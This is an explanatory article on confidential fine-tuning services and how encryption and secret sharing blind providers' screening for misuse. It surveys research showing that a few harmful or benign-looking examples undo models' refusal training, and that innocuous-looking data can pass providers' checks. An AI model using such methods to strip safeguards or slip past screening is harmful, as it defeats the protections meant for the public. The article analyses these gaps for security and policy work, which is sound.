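# Confidential fine-tuning and the screening of training data for misuse

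## Fine-tuning services, safety training and computing on hidden data

Confidential fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on data that the company running the training cannot read. It combines a service that AI companies sell to customers who want to adapt a model to their own work with a branch of cryptography for calculating with hidden numbers. This suits anyone with sensitive records, but it creates a problem for the company, because reading a customer's data is one way to find out that the customer wants a model that will help with crime.

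Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little more on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. An insurer might supply two thousand letters from policyholders, each with a good clerk's reply, and get back a model that answers letters in the same manner. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. The customer uploads the examples, the provider trains its own model on them, and the tuned model runs on the provider's servers, where the customer reaches it through a programming interface. The provider is the company that runs the service and usually owns the model. The base model is the model before fine-tuning. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, may be public, as with Meta's Llama models, or a trade secret. The customer controls only the data, and the provider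 chooses the training algorithm and its settings.

Changing every weight for every customer is expensive. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has become the usual one. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and uses W + BA in its place, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is a small number. Training changes only A and B. B starts out as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the tuned model is initially identical to the base model. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 131,072, less than one percent of that. On GPT-3, with r at 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, LoRA reduced the file stored for each customer from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The added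 weights are called an adapter, and because the base model is frozen, the adapter contains every change made to the model by training on the customer's data.

### How safety training comes undone

A model trained only to continue text from the web will continue almost anything, including a recipe for a bomb. Providers therefore put it through safety training, which makes it refuse harmful requests. One common method trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Others train it on judgements about which of two answers is better. Customers fine-tune the model after this, and providers do not normally repeat the safety training afterwards. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because repeating it for each customer would cost too much and might spoil the customisation the customer paid for.

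Because fine-tuning on the customer's data comes after safety training, it can override that training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, refuses to explain how to rob a bank. Alpaca is a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, none of which recommends robbing banks. After a short LoRA run on 1,600 Alpaca examples, the model starts its reply to the same request with a numbered plan for the robbery.

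*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford policy brief, summarises early experiments from 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Ten openly harmful examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in both models, and the training cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's public service. The tuned models then helped with bomb-making and malware, which the ten examples had not covered. The researchers also wrote examples that contained nothing harmful and that content moderation tools did not flag, but that trained the model to be more obliging. Between 10 and 100 of these had much the same effect. Popular harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though less.

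Fine-tuning can still weaken refusal in newer models. Asif and Amiri (2026) found in *RefusalGuard* that ten harmful examples rapidly broke down refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned 138 models on benign data, and 84 of them became more likely to comply with harmful requests, by at least ten percentage points. General instruction data caused most of this damage, while narrow material such as maths problems usually caused none.

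The reason so few examples are enough is partly clear. Henderson and colleagues concluded that the training teaches the model nothing new and only removes its refusals to do what it could already do. Measurements by Cao and colleagues are consistent with this, at least for benign data. A simple classifier fitted to the internal states of the original model still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 tuned models, so the models had kept the distinction but acted on it less.

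The damage is also easy to miss. Huang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a dataset for judging the sentiment of film reviews. As the share of harmful examples rose, the tuned model became more harmful but judged reviews about as well as before. A company that had included such examples by accident would not notice the problem if it tested only how well the model did its intended task.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

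Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on ciphertexts without the key. Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, compares it to a locked glovebox in which a jeweller's workers can assemble a ring that only the jeweller can take out. The simplest scheme in that paper encrypts a single bit. Suppose the secret key is the odd number 101. The key holder encrypts a 1 by adding a multiple of the key to a small odd number, for example 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and a 0 by adding a multiple of the key to a small even number, for example 4 + 5 × 101 = 509. To decrypt, the key holder divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. Somebody without the key can add the two ciphertexts to get 1,219, which leaves a remainder of 7, an odd number, as it should be for 1 + 0. Multiplying them gives 361,390, which leaves a remainder of 12, an even number, as it should be for 1 ×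 0. The remainders grow with every operation, and once they pass half the key, decryption goes wrong. Gentry found a way to refresh ciphertexts before that happens, so a computation can run to any length, which is what "fully" means in fully homomorphic encryption. In a fine-tuning service, the customer would encrypt the examples and keep the key, and the provider would carry out the training steps on ciphertexts.

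### Splitting a number into shares

Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking parts that reveal it only in combination. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), a design for tuning language models on hidden data, uses the two-party version. In a simple example, all arithmetic is modulo 10, so only the last digit counts. The customer has a data value, 7, and the provider has a model weight, 5. The customer picks a random digit, 3, keeps it, and sends the provider 7 − 3 = 4. The provider picks 6, keeps it, and sends the customer 5 − 6 = −1, which is 9 modulo 10. The provider learns nothing from the 4, because every digit was equally likely to arrive whatever the customer's number was.

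| | Customer holds | Provider holds | Together, modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data value | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Model weight | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Shares added up | 2 | 0 | 2 |

To add the two hidden numbers, each party adds its shares, and the parties exchange no messages. The last row is correct because 7 + 5 = 12.

Multiplication does not work this way. In shares, the product is (3 + 4) × (9 + 6), which expands to 3 × 9 + 4 × 6 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 9. The customer can compute 3 × 9 and the provider can compute 4 × 6, but 3 × 6 and 4 × 9 each need one number from each party, and neither party may share its number with the other.

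Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, explain the standard way out. Beforehand, the parties obtain shares of two random digits, a and b, and of their product c. Say a is 2, b is 8 and c is 6 (16 modulo 10). Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of the data value and announces the result, and the two announcements add up to d = 7 − 2 = 5. They do the same with b and the weight, which gives e = 5 − 8 = 7 modulo 10. The provider does not know a, so it cannot work back from d to the data value, and b protects the weight from the customer in the same way. The product is then

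de + db + ea + c = 35 + 40 + 14 + 6 = 95,

or 5 modulo 10, which matches 7 × 5 = 35. Since d and e are now public and the parties hold shares of a, b and c, each can compute its own share of the answer alone. But every multiplication has cost a round of announcements and a fresh set of a, b and c.

Training a language model takes a huge number of multiplications, as well as functions such as the exponential that the parties must build from simpler steps. *SecP-Tuning* reports that a single step of ordinary fine-tuning by this method took about ten minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic on RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters and is tiny by present standards.

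In multiparty computation (MPC), parties compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the agreed output. That output can still reveal a secret input. If the parties in the example reveal the sum, 2, the customer can subtract 7 to find the provider's weight. Choosing what to reveal at the end, and to whom, therefore needs as much care as designing the protocol.

### When a party misbehaves

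A party's view consists of its own input, its random choices and the messages it receives during a protocol. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from its view. For example, a provider is semi-honest if it runs the agreed software faithfully but its engineers later search the logs for patients' names. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol. In the table above, a malicious customer could add 1 to its share of the sum before the parties open it. The answer would then be 3 instead of 2, and the provider could not detect the change from its view.

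Some protocols withstand malicious parties, but they have higher overhead. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) cite high overhead, especially in the malicious setting, as a reason MPC remains rare in real applications. *SecP-Tuning* assumes semi-honest parties for speed, while acknowledging that the malicious setting is more realistic.

A fine-tuning protocol can meet cryptographers' definition of security and still allow misuse. The definition compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted helper, who collects each party's input in private, does the calculation and returns the result. The protocol is secure if a cheating party can achieve nothing in it that they could not also achieve with the helper. But the helper accepts any input, so a customer who submits ten harmful examples and then follows every step breaks no rule and counts as semi-honest. The stronger kind of security does not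 change this, because the definition covers how the parties compute and leaves them free to choose their inputs.

Holding a party to its input takes further tools. One is a commitment, a short value that fixes data in advance without revealing it. Commitments can be made with a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles any text into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose a bidder in an auction adds a long random number to the bid, hashes the two together and publishes the resulting string. Rivals cannot read the bid, and the bidder cannot change it later, because nobody can feasibly find another bid that produces the same string. The random number stops rivals from hashing every plausible bid until one matches. A customer can commit to a training set in the same way.

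A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. Evans and colleagues use the example of Alice, who wants to convince Bob that she knows how to colour a graph with three colours so that no two connected points match, without showing him the colouring. The graph can be thought of as a map, where countries that share a border must have different colours. In the classic protocol, Alice shuffles the three colours at random, commits to the colour of every country and lets Bob pick one border. She opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and Bob checks that their colours differ. They repeat this many times, with a new shuffle each round. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border in every round has the same colour on both sides, so after enough rounds Bob is almost certain to pick one. If Alice is honest, Bob sees only pairs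 of random, differing colours. A zero-knowledge proof could similarly show that a hidden training set passes some filter.

### Two customers with the same request

A hospital that wants a model to summarise its discharge notes has good reason to keep those notes from the provider. Gentry points out that storing medical records off-site without encryption may be illegal, and US health privacy law and EU data protection law restrict who may see them. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality regardless of what the provider promises. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples has just as much reason to hide those examples from the provider.

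A provider can screen the training examples before or during training (a data check) or screen the tuned model afterwards (a model check), and providers already do some of both. In 2024, Henderson and colleagues listed filters on customers' data among the possible remedies. They thought none of the remedies foolproof, and they warned that protecting closed models might mean letting companies automatically inspect all customer data, which confidential fine-tuning exists to prevent.

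Better encryption can't help the provider tell the two customers apart either. By the modern standard for a secure scheme, as Gentry states it, an observer who sees a ciphertext cannot tell which of two messages it contains, even if the observer wrote both. If a provider could distinguish an encrypted batch of discharge notes from an encrypted batch of harmful examples of the same length, it would have broken the encryption.

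## What providers check today, and how well it works

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, fine-tunes OpenAI's models for business customers. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check of the data before training and a check of the model afterward. The document is undated, but it probably predates the April 2025 release of GPT-4.1, because it names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 as the most advanced models that customers can tune.

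### One job on Azure

While importing the insurer's file, Azure scans it for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and a category that Microsoft calls hate and fairness. If the scan finds any of these above a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. Azure then tells the insurer which categories it found, asks it to fix the data, and doesn't charge for the job. Azure's software has to read the letters and replies in plain text to run this scan.

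Insurers' mail includes accounts of car crashes and, for life insurers, suicides. Whether these letters fail the scan depends on its severity threshold, which Microsoft does not state. Customers cannot change this threshold, even if Microsoft has let them relax the filters on their deployed models.

If the letters pass, Azure trains the model and then tests it before the insurer can use it. Azure simulates a conversation with the tuned model and checks for harmful answers in the same four categories. If the rate of harmful answers is above an acceptable level, Azure withholds the model, names the categories and suggests that the insurer review the training data. The insurer does not pay for the failed run.

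Microsoft uses its standard safety metrics for this test, and its documents on those metrics give some idea of how the test might work. Microsoft gives customers who want to test their own applications a version of GPT-4o that runs adversarial attacks on the application, and a second GPT-4o model that labels the risk in each answer from very low to high. The score is a defect rate, which Microsoft defines as the percentage of undesired content in the responses, so six bad answers out of 200 would be a defect rate of 3 percent. Microsoft does not say how many questions it puts to a tuned model or what defect rate it accepts. A test of this kind needs a tuned model that can answer questions and software that can read the answers, but not the insurer's letters.

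Microsoft also promises to run the checks in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's other Azure resources. It says the checks leave no stored copy of the training data and that Azure keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable. If kept, these promises protect the insurer against careless storage and curious staff. But Azure still has to read the letters, so the promises do not help a customer who is not allowed to show them to the provider.

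### OpenAI's test of the tuned model

OpenAI also tunes its models for customers directly. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, has no date either, but it mentions the closure of the service, which OpenAI announced in May 2026, so the current text is from that month or later. It describes a model check that covers more ground than Azure's. After training, OpenAI assesses the tuned model in 13 categories:

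- hate, threatening hate and threatening harassment
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- statements of intent to self-harm, and instructions for it
- violence
- instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting
- praise or assistance for ideologies that OpenAI's policies rule out
- advice that violates those policies
- sensitive data and highly sensitive data

OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category and blocks the model from deployment if too many of the evaluated examples in any category fail. The customer can look up which categories failed, and OpenAI suggests using this to decide what training data to add. This helps an honest customer with a flawed dataset, but a dishonest customer gets the same information.

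The category for illicit acts matters for misuse like that in the 2023 experiments, where tuned models helped with malware. Instructions for writing malware contain no violence, sex, hate or self-harm, so it is unclear whether Azure's four categories would cover them.

The guide does not describe a scan of the uploaded examples, though OpenAI may well run one. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples, the size of the harmful datasets in the 2023 experiments, so its minimum file size does not keep such datasets out.

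OpenAI also saves a copy of the model after each pass through the training data, and customers can use the last three copies as well as the finished model. A model check has to cover all of these versions. Further training on the same data can make a model better or worse, so an earlier copy could fail a check that the finished model passes.

### The closure of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to a schedule it last updated in November 2026 or later. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it extended this to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027.

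Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models that the guide lists for supervised fine-tuning, on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes either model on the last possible day will have about a week to use the tuned version, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

The schedule does not explain the closure, but OpenAI gave reasons in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that fewer uses require fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and prompting has become cheaper and faster. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and has an interest in the shift away from fine-tuning. The quoted passages do not mention misuse,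 so the closure is weak evidence about whether OpenAI thought its checks were working.

Sawers notes that Google still tunes Gemini models for customers and that Amazon still tunes Anthropic's Claude. In February, davevoutila (2026) said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers of Microsoft's Azure platform could continue to tune those two OpenAI models. Azure's checks may therefore outlast OpenAI's.

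### Amazon, Google and Thinking Machines Lab

Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from several developers, including Anthropic. AWS's undated *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes an error message for jobs that automated tests have flagged as possibly inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS advises customers to make sure that the training dataset contains nothing contrary to Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if the error persists. AWS therefore seems to screen the data using rules that Anthropic wrote, but it does not describe the tests or say how strict they are.

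AWS's *Monitor your model customization job* (2026), a January draft for Amazon's European cloud, lists no check of the tuned model. It divides a job into validation, data processing and training, with no stage afterwards. Amazon could still be testing tuned models elsewhere, but a customer reading these documents would expect only a data check.

Google's documents are even less informative. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* is undated but probably from 2026, since its sample code names Gemini 3.5 Flash. It explains how customers can track the training loss and the share of words, or pieces of words, that the model predicts correctly. Customers can also have an automatic evaluation run after training, but they write the criteria themselves, and Google's example is a score for fluency. An older Google Cloud overview, also undated and written for the Gemini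 2.0 and 2.5 models, describes the same kinds of measurement. Neither document describes a check for misuse. Google may have one and prefer not to publish the details, but outsiders cannot rely on an undocumented check.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that block harmful output while Gemini is in use but do not directly influence how the model behaves. If Google applies them to a tuned model, they could catch some harmful answers even after training has removed the model's refusals. They work only if the answers pass through Google's servers in readable form.

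The AI company Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, a service that tunes open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Its *Service Terms of Use*, last revised on 10 January 2026, allow the company to monitor customers' data and use of the service, by automated or manual review, but do not require it to. Customers are responsible for their own datasets, and the company can suspend anyone who breaks its rules. The terms do not mention a test that a dataset or tuned model must pass.

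Tinker's terms also allow customers to download some tuned weights, after which the company can no longer monitor how they use the model. Strict checks would achieve less at Tinker than at OpenAI, because a customer whom Tinker turns away can train the same base model on rented hardware if its weights are public. Customers have no other copy of a closed model like GPT-4.1 to train.

Thinking Machines Lab has since added a *Model Acceptable Use Policy* for its own models. The policy, updated on 15 July 2026, forbids users from disabling or removing a model's built-in safety measures to produce prohibited content. This gives the company grounds to act against customers who break the rule, but does not help it detect them.

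Tinker's standard terms forbid customers from uploading data that is subject to legal safeguards, such as health and financial information. The hospital with the discharge notes therefore cannot use the service unless it negotiates a separate agreement. The rule spares the company from handling medical records, but the hospital still has the need that confidential fine-tuning is supposed to meet.

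### Developers who already cannot see the data

When a cloud company runs the fine-tuning, the model's developer may already be unable to read the training data. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) told customers that their training data would stay within their AWS environment. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* (undated) says that Amazon stores the tuned model but does not keep the training data after the job is done or pass it to third parties. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* (undated) says that developers have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models.

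Anthropic did the safety training, but Amazon is the provider, and only Amazon can examine the customer's data. This works for Anthropic if it trusts Amazon to apply its policies. It gives the customer much weaker secrecy than encryption would, because Amazon can still read the data. If the customer encrypted the data against Amazon as well, nobody could screen it on Anthropic's behalf.

Anthropic also said in 2024 that its fine-tuning technique preserved the low risk of harmful outputs in the Claude 3 models. This suggests a defence built into the training itself, but Anthropic gave no details.

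The same division of labour applies when customers use models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (2026), Amazon normally retains all prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so that software can check them for abuse, and its staff may review whatever the software flags. For most OpenAI models, it retains only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. It shares none of this data with the models' developers.

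AWS's retention rules once required customers of certain models to let AWS share their prompts and answers with the model's developer. AWS's *Data retention*, from 2026, describes that setting as legacy and says that Amazon no longer shares such content. Some developers still require human review as a condition of access to their models, but Amazon's staff now carry it out. These rules cover prompts and answers, and none of them lets the developer see the training data.

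### Mistakes on readable data

Even a provider that can read all the training data makes mistakes, so confidential fine-tuning should not be compared with a perfect check. The error rates are hard to estimate because the documents from Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon do not give the share of harmful jobs that their checks catch or the share of harmless jobs that they reject. Outsiders can rely only on a few customer complaints and some research.

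Ayala (2025) complained about a failed fine-tuning job in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier, and the job failed because Azure found violence in the validation file, the examples used to measure how well training is going. The error message listed 70 next to "violence", presumably the number of offending lines. Ayala wrote that the classifier needed those examples and that Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify its content filters. By Microsoft's description, the data check worked as intended, because that approval does not affect the thresholds for fine-tuning.

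Content moderation classifiers are an ordinary use of fine-tuning. Anthropic demonstrated it by training Claude 3 Haiku to identify insults, threats and explicit content on internet forums, which raised the model's accuracy from 81.5 to 99.6 percent. The training data for such a classifier presumably has to include insults and threats, so a scan that measures only how unpleasant the text is will not reliably distinguish it from data meant to train a model to produce them.

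AWS acknowledges on its blog for public-sector customers that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, though it is writing about the use of models, not tuning. Its examples include police analysts who review threats and health workers who process notes from crisis interventions. Amazon has dealt with this partly by vetting customers. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (October 2025) announced that organisations with an approved business purpose could adjust the moderation of two of Amazon's own models, but not the controls that protect children and privacy. Approving a customer's purpose does not require reading the customer's data, but a customer can lie about its purpose.

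Other complaints are about inconsistency. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer described tuning GPT-4.1 mini for an apparently harmless task, turning questions about data into plans for analysing it. The tuned model failed the safety test. The customer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same dataset, settings and random seed, and that model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

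Customers have also lost fine-tuning jobs to faults in the testing software. In March and May 2026, users on OpenAI's forum reported internal errors during a moderation test called "refusals_v3". The name suggests that OpenAI tests whether tuned models still refuse harmful requests. These anecdotes show that wrongful rejections happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people whose jobs go smoothly have no reason to post.

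Even a good check could produce many such complaints, because most customers are honest. Suppose 100 of 100,000 jobs are malicious, and a check catches 90 percent of the malicious jobs and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the others. It would stop 90 malicious jobs and 1,998 honest ones, so about 96 percent of the rejected jobs would be honest. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever misuse is rare. Somebody then has to review the appeals, and the obvious way is to look at the flagged examples, but a confidential service would need another method.

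Checks also let harmful jobs through. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that harmless-looking training data could pass the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and still introduce harmful behaviour.

A data check can also miss unintended damage. For example, a scan for violence or hate would find little in the Alpaca instructions, and only a test of the tuned model could show that training on them had weakened its refusals.

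Testing the model is also limited, because it can cover only a sample of what people might ask. If a tuned model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of the questions in some category, and the provider asks n questions drawn at random from that category, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that fails 1 percent of the time and a test of 100 questions, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Asking more questions lowers this chance but makes the test more expensive. The provider also has to tolerate a few failures, because even a base model sometimes gives a bad answer, and a threshold of zero would block many honest customers. Research tools that examine a tuned model's internals may find problems that questioning misses, but the providers do not mention using them in their documents.

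The table lists the checks that these companies document. All the checks except customer vetting and terms of use depend on reading either the training data or the tuned model's output.

| Check | What it reads | When it runs | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data check (Azure, and Bedrock for Claude) | The training examples in plain text, and on Azure the validation examples too | Before training | Openly harmful examples, along with some that honest customers need |
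| Model check (Azure, OpenAI) | The tuned model's answers to test questions | After training, before deployment | Models that often give harmful answers in the tested categories, whatever data caused it |
| Output filters (Google) | The model's answers | While the model is in use | Individual harmful answers |
| Abuse monitoring (Bedrock) | Customers' prompts and the model's answers | During use and for up to 30 days afterwards | Continued misuse, once some has already happened |
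| Vetting of customers (Amazon, for its Nova models) | The customer's stated purpose | Before Amazon relaxes the moderation settings | Relaxed settings for customers without an approved purpose |
| Terms of use (Thinking Machines Lab) | Nothing, unless the company chooses to look | From the moment the customer accepts them | Further use of the service by a customer whom the company has caught |

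## What encryption hides from the provider in each design

If a hospital encrypts its discharge notes before uploading them, a scan like Azure's cannot read them. What else the provider loses depends on the design, mainly on who can read the training data, who ends up with the adapter, and whether the base model is public. Who can read the data determines whether it can be checked, and who holds the adapter mostly determines whether the tuned model can be checked. If the customer holds the adapter and can download the base model, the provider cannot withhold the tuned model, even if it learns that the model is dangerous.

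Some designs withhold the training text from the provider but leave it fairly easy to recover. In split learning, the customer runs the first and last few layers of the model and the provider runs the rest. The provider receives only activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, tested this design on OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. From what the customer sent, an attack could reconstruct the training text with scores of 86 to 94 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the original. Rounding the numbers and training the customer's layers to disguise their input reduced the scores to between 28 and 41. A provider could use such an attack as a crude data check, although customers choose split learning to prevent that. The four designs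 below block the attack by hiding the numbers cryptographically.

### Zama: the customer keeps the adapter

Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, present a protocol from the encryption company Zama. It is for customers who want to tune a public model but lack the hardware. The customer keeps the two small LoRA matrices, A and B, and the provider holds the large weight matrices of the base model. Each of these large matrices requires a round trip:

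1. The customer encrypts x, the list of numbers that represents a token (a word or piece of a word) at this point in the model, and sends it to the provider.
2. The provider multiplies the ciphertext by the weight matrix W and returns the result, still encrypted.
3. The customer decrypts Wx, adds BAx from its own matrices, and applies whatever function comes next in the model.
4. The customer encrypts the result and sends it off for the next multiplication.

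Gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce the error, travel back through the layers in the same way. The customer then updates A and B on its own computer. This division suits homomorphic encryption because the provider only multiplies encrypted numbers by known ones. The functions that are awkward to compute on ciphertexts run unencrypted on the customer's side.

The provider cannot read the ciphertexts, and it never receives A or B in any form. Frery and colleagues assume a semi-honest provider, and the only leaks they mention are the number and timing of the computations. Traffic grows with the number of tokens, so the provider can estimate how much text the customer is training on, but not what the text is about.

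Frery and colleagues assume a public base model, and the protocol would not protect a secret one, because the customer learns Wx for any x it chooses. If x has a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, Wx is the first column of W. In a model that uses 2,048 numbers per token, 2,048 such requests would copy a whole square matrix, apart from rounding errors.

In this design, the provider cannot run any check that involves reading anything. The customer ends up with a readable adapter for a model that anyone can download. The provider cannot test the tuned model, filter its answers or withhold it.

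### Rho and colleagues: an adapter under the customer's key

*Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) leaves almost all the work to the provider. The customer converts its text into embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens, then encrypts them and sends them to the provider. The customer can then go offline while the provider carries out every training step on ciphertexts, including the updates to A and B. Because the updates depend on the customer's data, the trained A and B are also encrypted under the customer's key. To use the model, the customer sends an encrypted question. The provider runs it through the readable base weights and the encrypted adapter, and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt.

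LoRA makes training on encrypted data much faster. In Rho and colleagues' tests, multiplying two encrypted matrices took 1.26 seconds, while multiplying an encrypted matrix by a readable one of the same size took 0.28 seconds. Full fine-tuning would turn the change to every weight matrix into a large encrypted matrix, but LoRA limits multiplication between encrypted matrices to the small matrices A and B. This cut a training step from 424 seconds to 77, and replacing softmax, a function in the attention layers that is hard to compute on ciphertexts, with a simpler one cut it to 61.

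The provider stores the adapter but cannot read it. It can run its own test questions through the tuned model, but the answers are encrypted under the customer's key, so the provider cannot score them in OpenAI's 13 categories or any others. It could ask the customer to decrypt them, but a dishonest customer could lie about the result. Output filters and abuse monitoring also fail because the provider cannot read the model's answers.

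The provider still controls who uses the tuned model, because the base weights and the adapter stay on its servers. If a victim or the police report a customer, the provider can ban that customer and so cut off access to the model, but it has little chance of finding such a customer by itself. The arrangement also suits a closed base model better than Zama's does, though Rho and colleagues warn that their design gives the base weights no strict cryptographic protection and does not address the theft of models through their answers.

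### SecP-Tuning: a secret base model and a tuned prompt

*SecP-Tuning* is meant for a provider whose base model is secret. The customer trains a prompt instead of an adapter. The prompt is 50 lists of numbers placed before the customer's text as if they were the embeddings of 50 extra tokens, though they need not match any real word. Training changes only the prompt, so checks that would examine an adapter would examine the prompt instead.

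The provider splits its model's weights between two servers. The customer puts the current prompt in front of a training example, splits the resulting numbers into two shares and sends one to each server. The servers run the model on the shares, and each returns a share of the output. The customer adds these together to get the output and calculates how wrong it was. A gradient-free optimiser on the customer's computer then chooses new prompts to try. In the experiments, it tried 20 variants at a time, within a total budget of 8,000 model runs.

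The two servers must not collude, since together they hold every share. The provider can therefore run at most one of them and needs an independent company to run the other.

According to *SecP-Tuning*, the provider receives no information about the updated prompt. The labels also stay with the customer. The provider therefore has no data to scan, no tuned prompt to test and no readable answers to filter. It can still refuse to serve a customer, because it keeps the base model and the prompt is useless without it.

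The servers do the same work whether the customer is training a prompt or using one: they run the model forward on hidden input. A provider that lets customers submit hidden embeddings and see the model's output scores is therefore offering confidential fine-tuning, even if it doesn't intend to. Limiting queries enough to prevent tuning would probably drive away honest users too, since 8,000 queries is not many for a business.

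### VeilTune: the provider receives the adapter

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different commercial arrangement, in which the provider owns an adapter and wants to train it on someone else's data. For example, a software company that sells hospitals a classifier for discharge notes might want to improve it with one hospital's notes. The company must not see the notes, and the hospital must not obtain the adapter.

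The base model is public. In the experiments it is RoBERTa-large, which has 24 blocks of layers, and the adapter changes only the last eight. The hospital can therefore run the first 16 blocks on its own computer without any cryptography. It splits the resulting numbers and the labels into shares, and the company splits its adapter. From there, the forward pass, the gradient computation and the adapter update all run in MPC. After training, the hospital sends its share of the finished adapter to the company, which adds the two shares together, and the hospital receives nothing. A third party, which must not collude with either side, supplies the random numbers that multiplication on shares uses up.

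Xie and colleagues hid every intermediate result because earlier protocols show some of them to the customer. In split learning, the customer sees activations that depend on the adapter. On film reviews, the customer could use a single batch of 32 examples to build a copy of the adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2 percent of test inputs. Xie and colleagues also attacked a version of *SecP-Tuning* in which the provider owned an adapter and the customer saw only the scores for each label. The best copy from one training step agreed with the original on 94.3 percent of test inputs. A model that the customer trained alone on its own 32 examples reached 88.1 percent agreement, so the scores revealed a modest amount about the adapter. High agreement is also easier to reach with only two possible labels than with a model that writes text.

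Such copying could also undermine a check of the finished model. If the provider finds the model harmful and withholds it, the customer may already have copied it during training. VeilTune prevents this because the customer sees nothing that depends on the adapter.

In VeilTune the provider holds the adapter in readable form, so it can test the tuned model as it would in an ordinary service and withhold the model if the test goes badly. Output filters and abuse monitoring also work, as long as people use the model without encryption. But VeilTune protects data only during training, and a hospital that hides its notes during training will probably want to hide them during use too. The filters and monitoring would then no longer work, though the provider could still test the model before deployment.

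The hospital gives up some privacy in this design. The provider needs the finished adapter for its model check, but a cautious customer would rather not hand it over, because it may reveal something about the notes used to train it. *SecP-Tuning* cites this risk as a reason to keep the updated parameters from the provider. VeilTune's security goal does not cover attacks that need only the finished adapter.

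Xie and colleagues describe VeilTune as, to the best of their knowledge, the first protocol that fine-tunes a language model with gradients computed entirely in MPC. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed training on shares of both the data and the trainable parameters, also assuming semi-honest parties. It is designed for many customers to improve one model together while hiding each customer's update from the provider. A provider could test the combined model, but a failed test would not show whose data caused the failure.

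### Why a cleverer data check would not help

VeilTune's security definition prevents the provider from learning anything useful about the data from the messages it receives during training, beyond what the starting adapter, the final adapter and the permitted leakage reveal. It does this by requiring a simulator, an efficient program that imitates the provider's view using only those three inputs. No efficient test may distinguish the imitation from the real view noticeably better than guessing.

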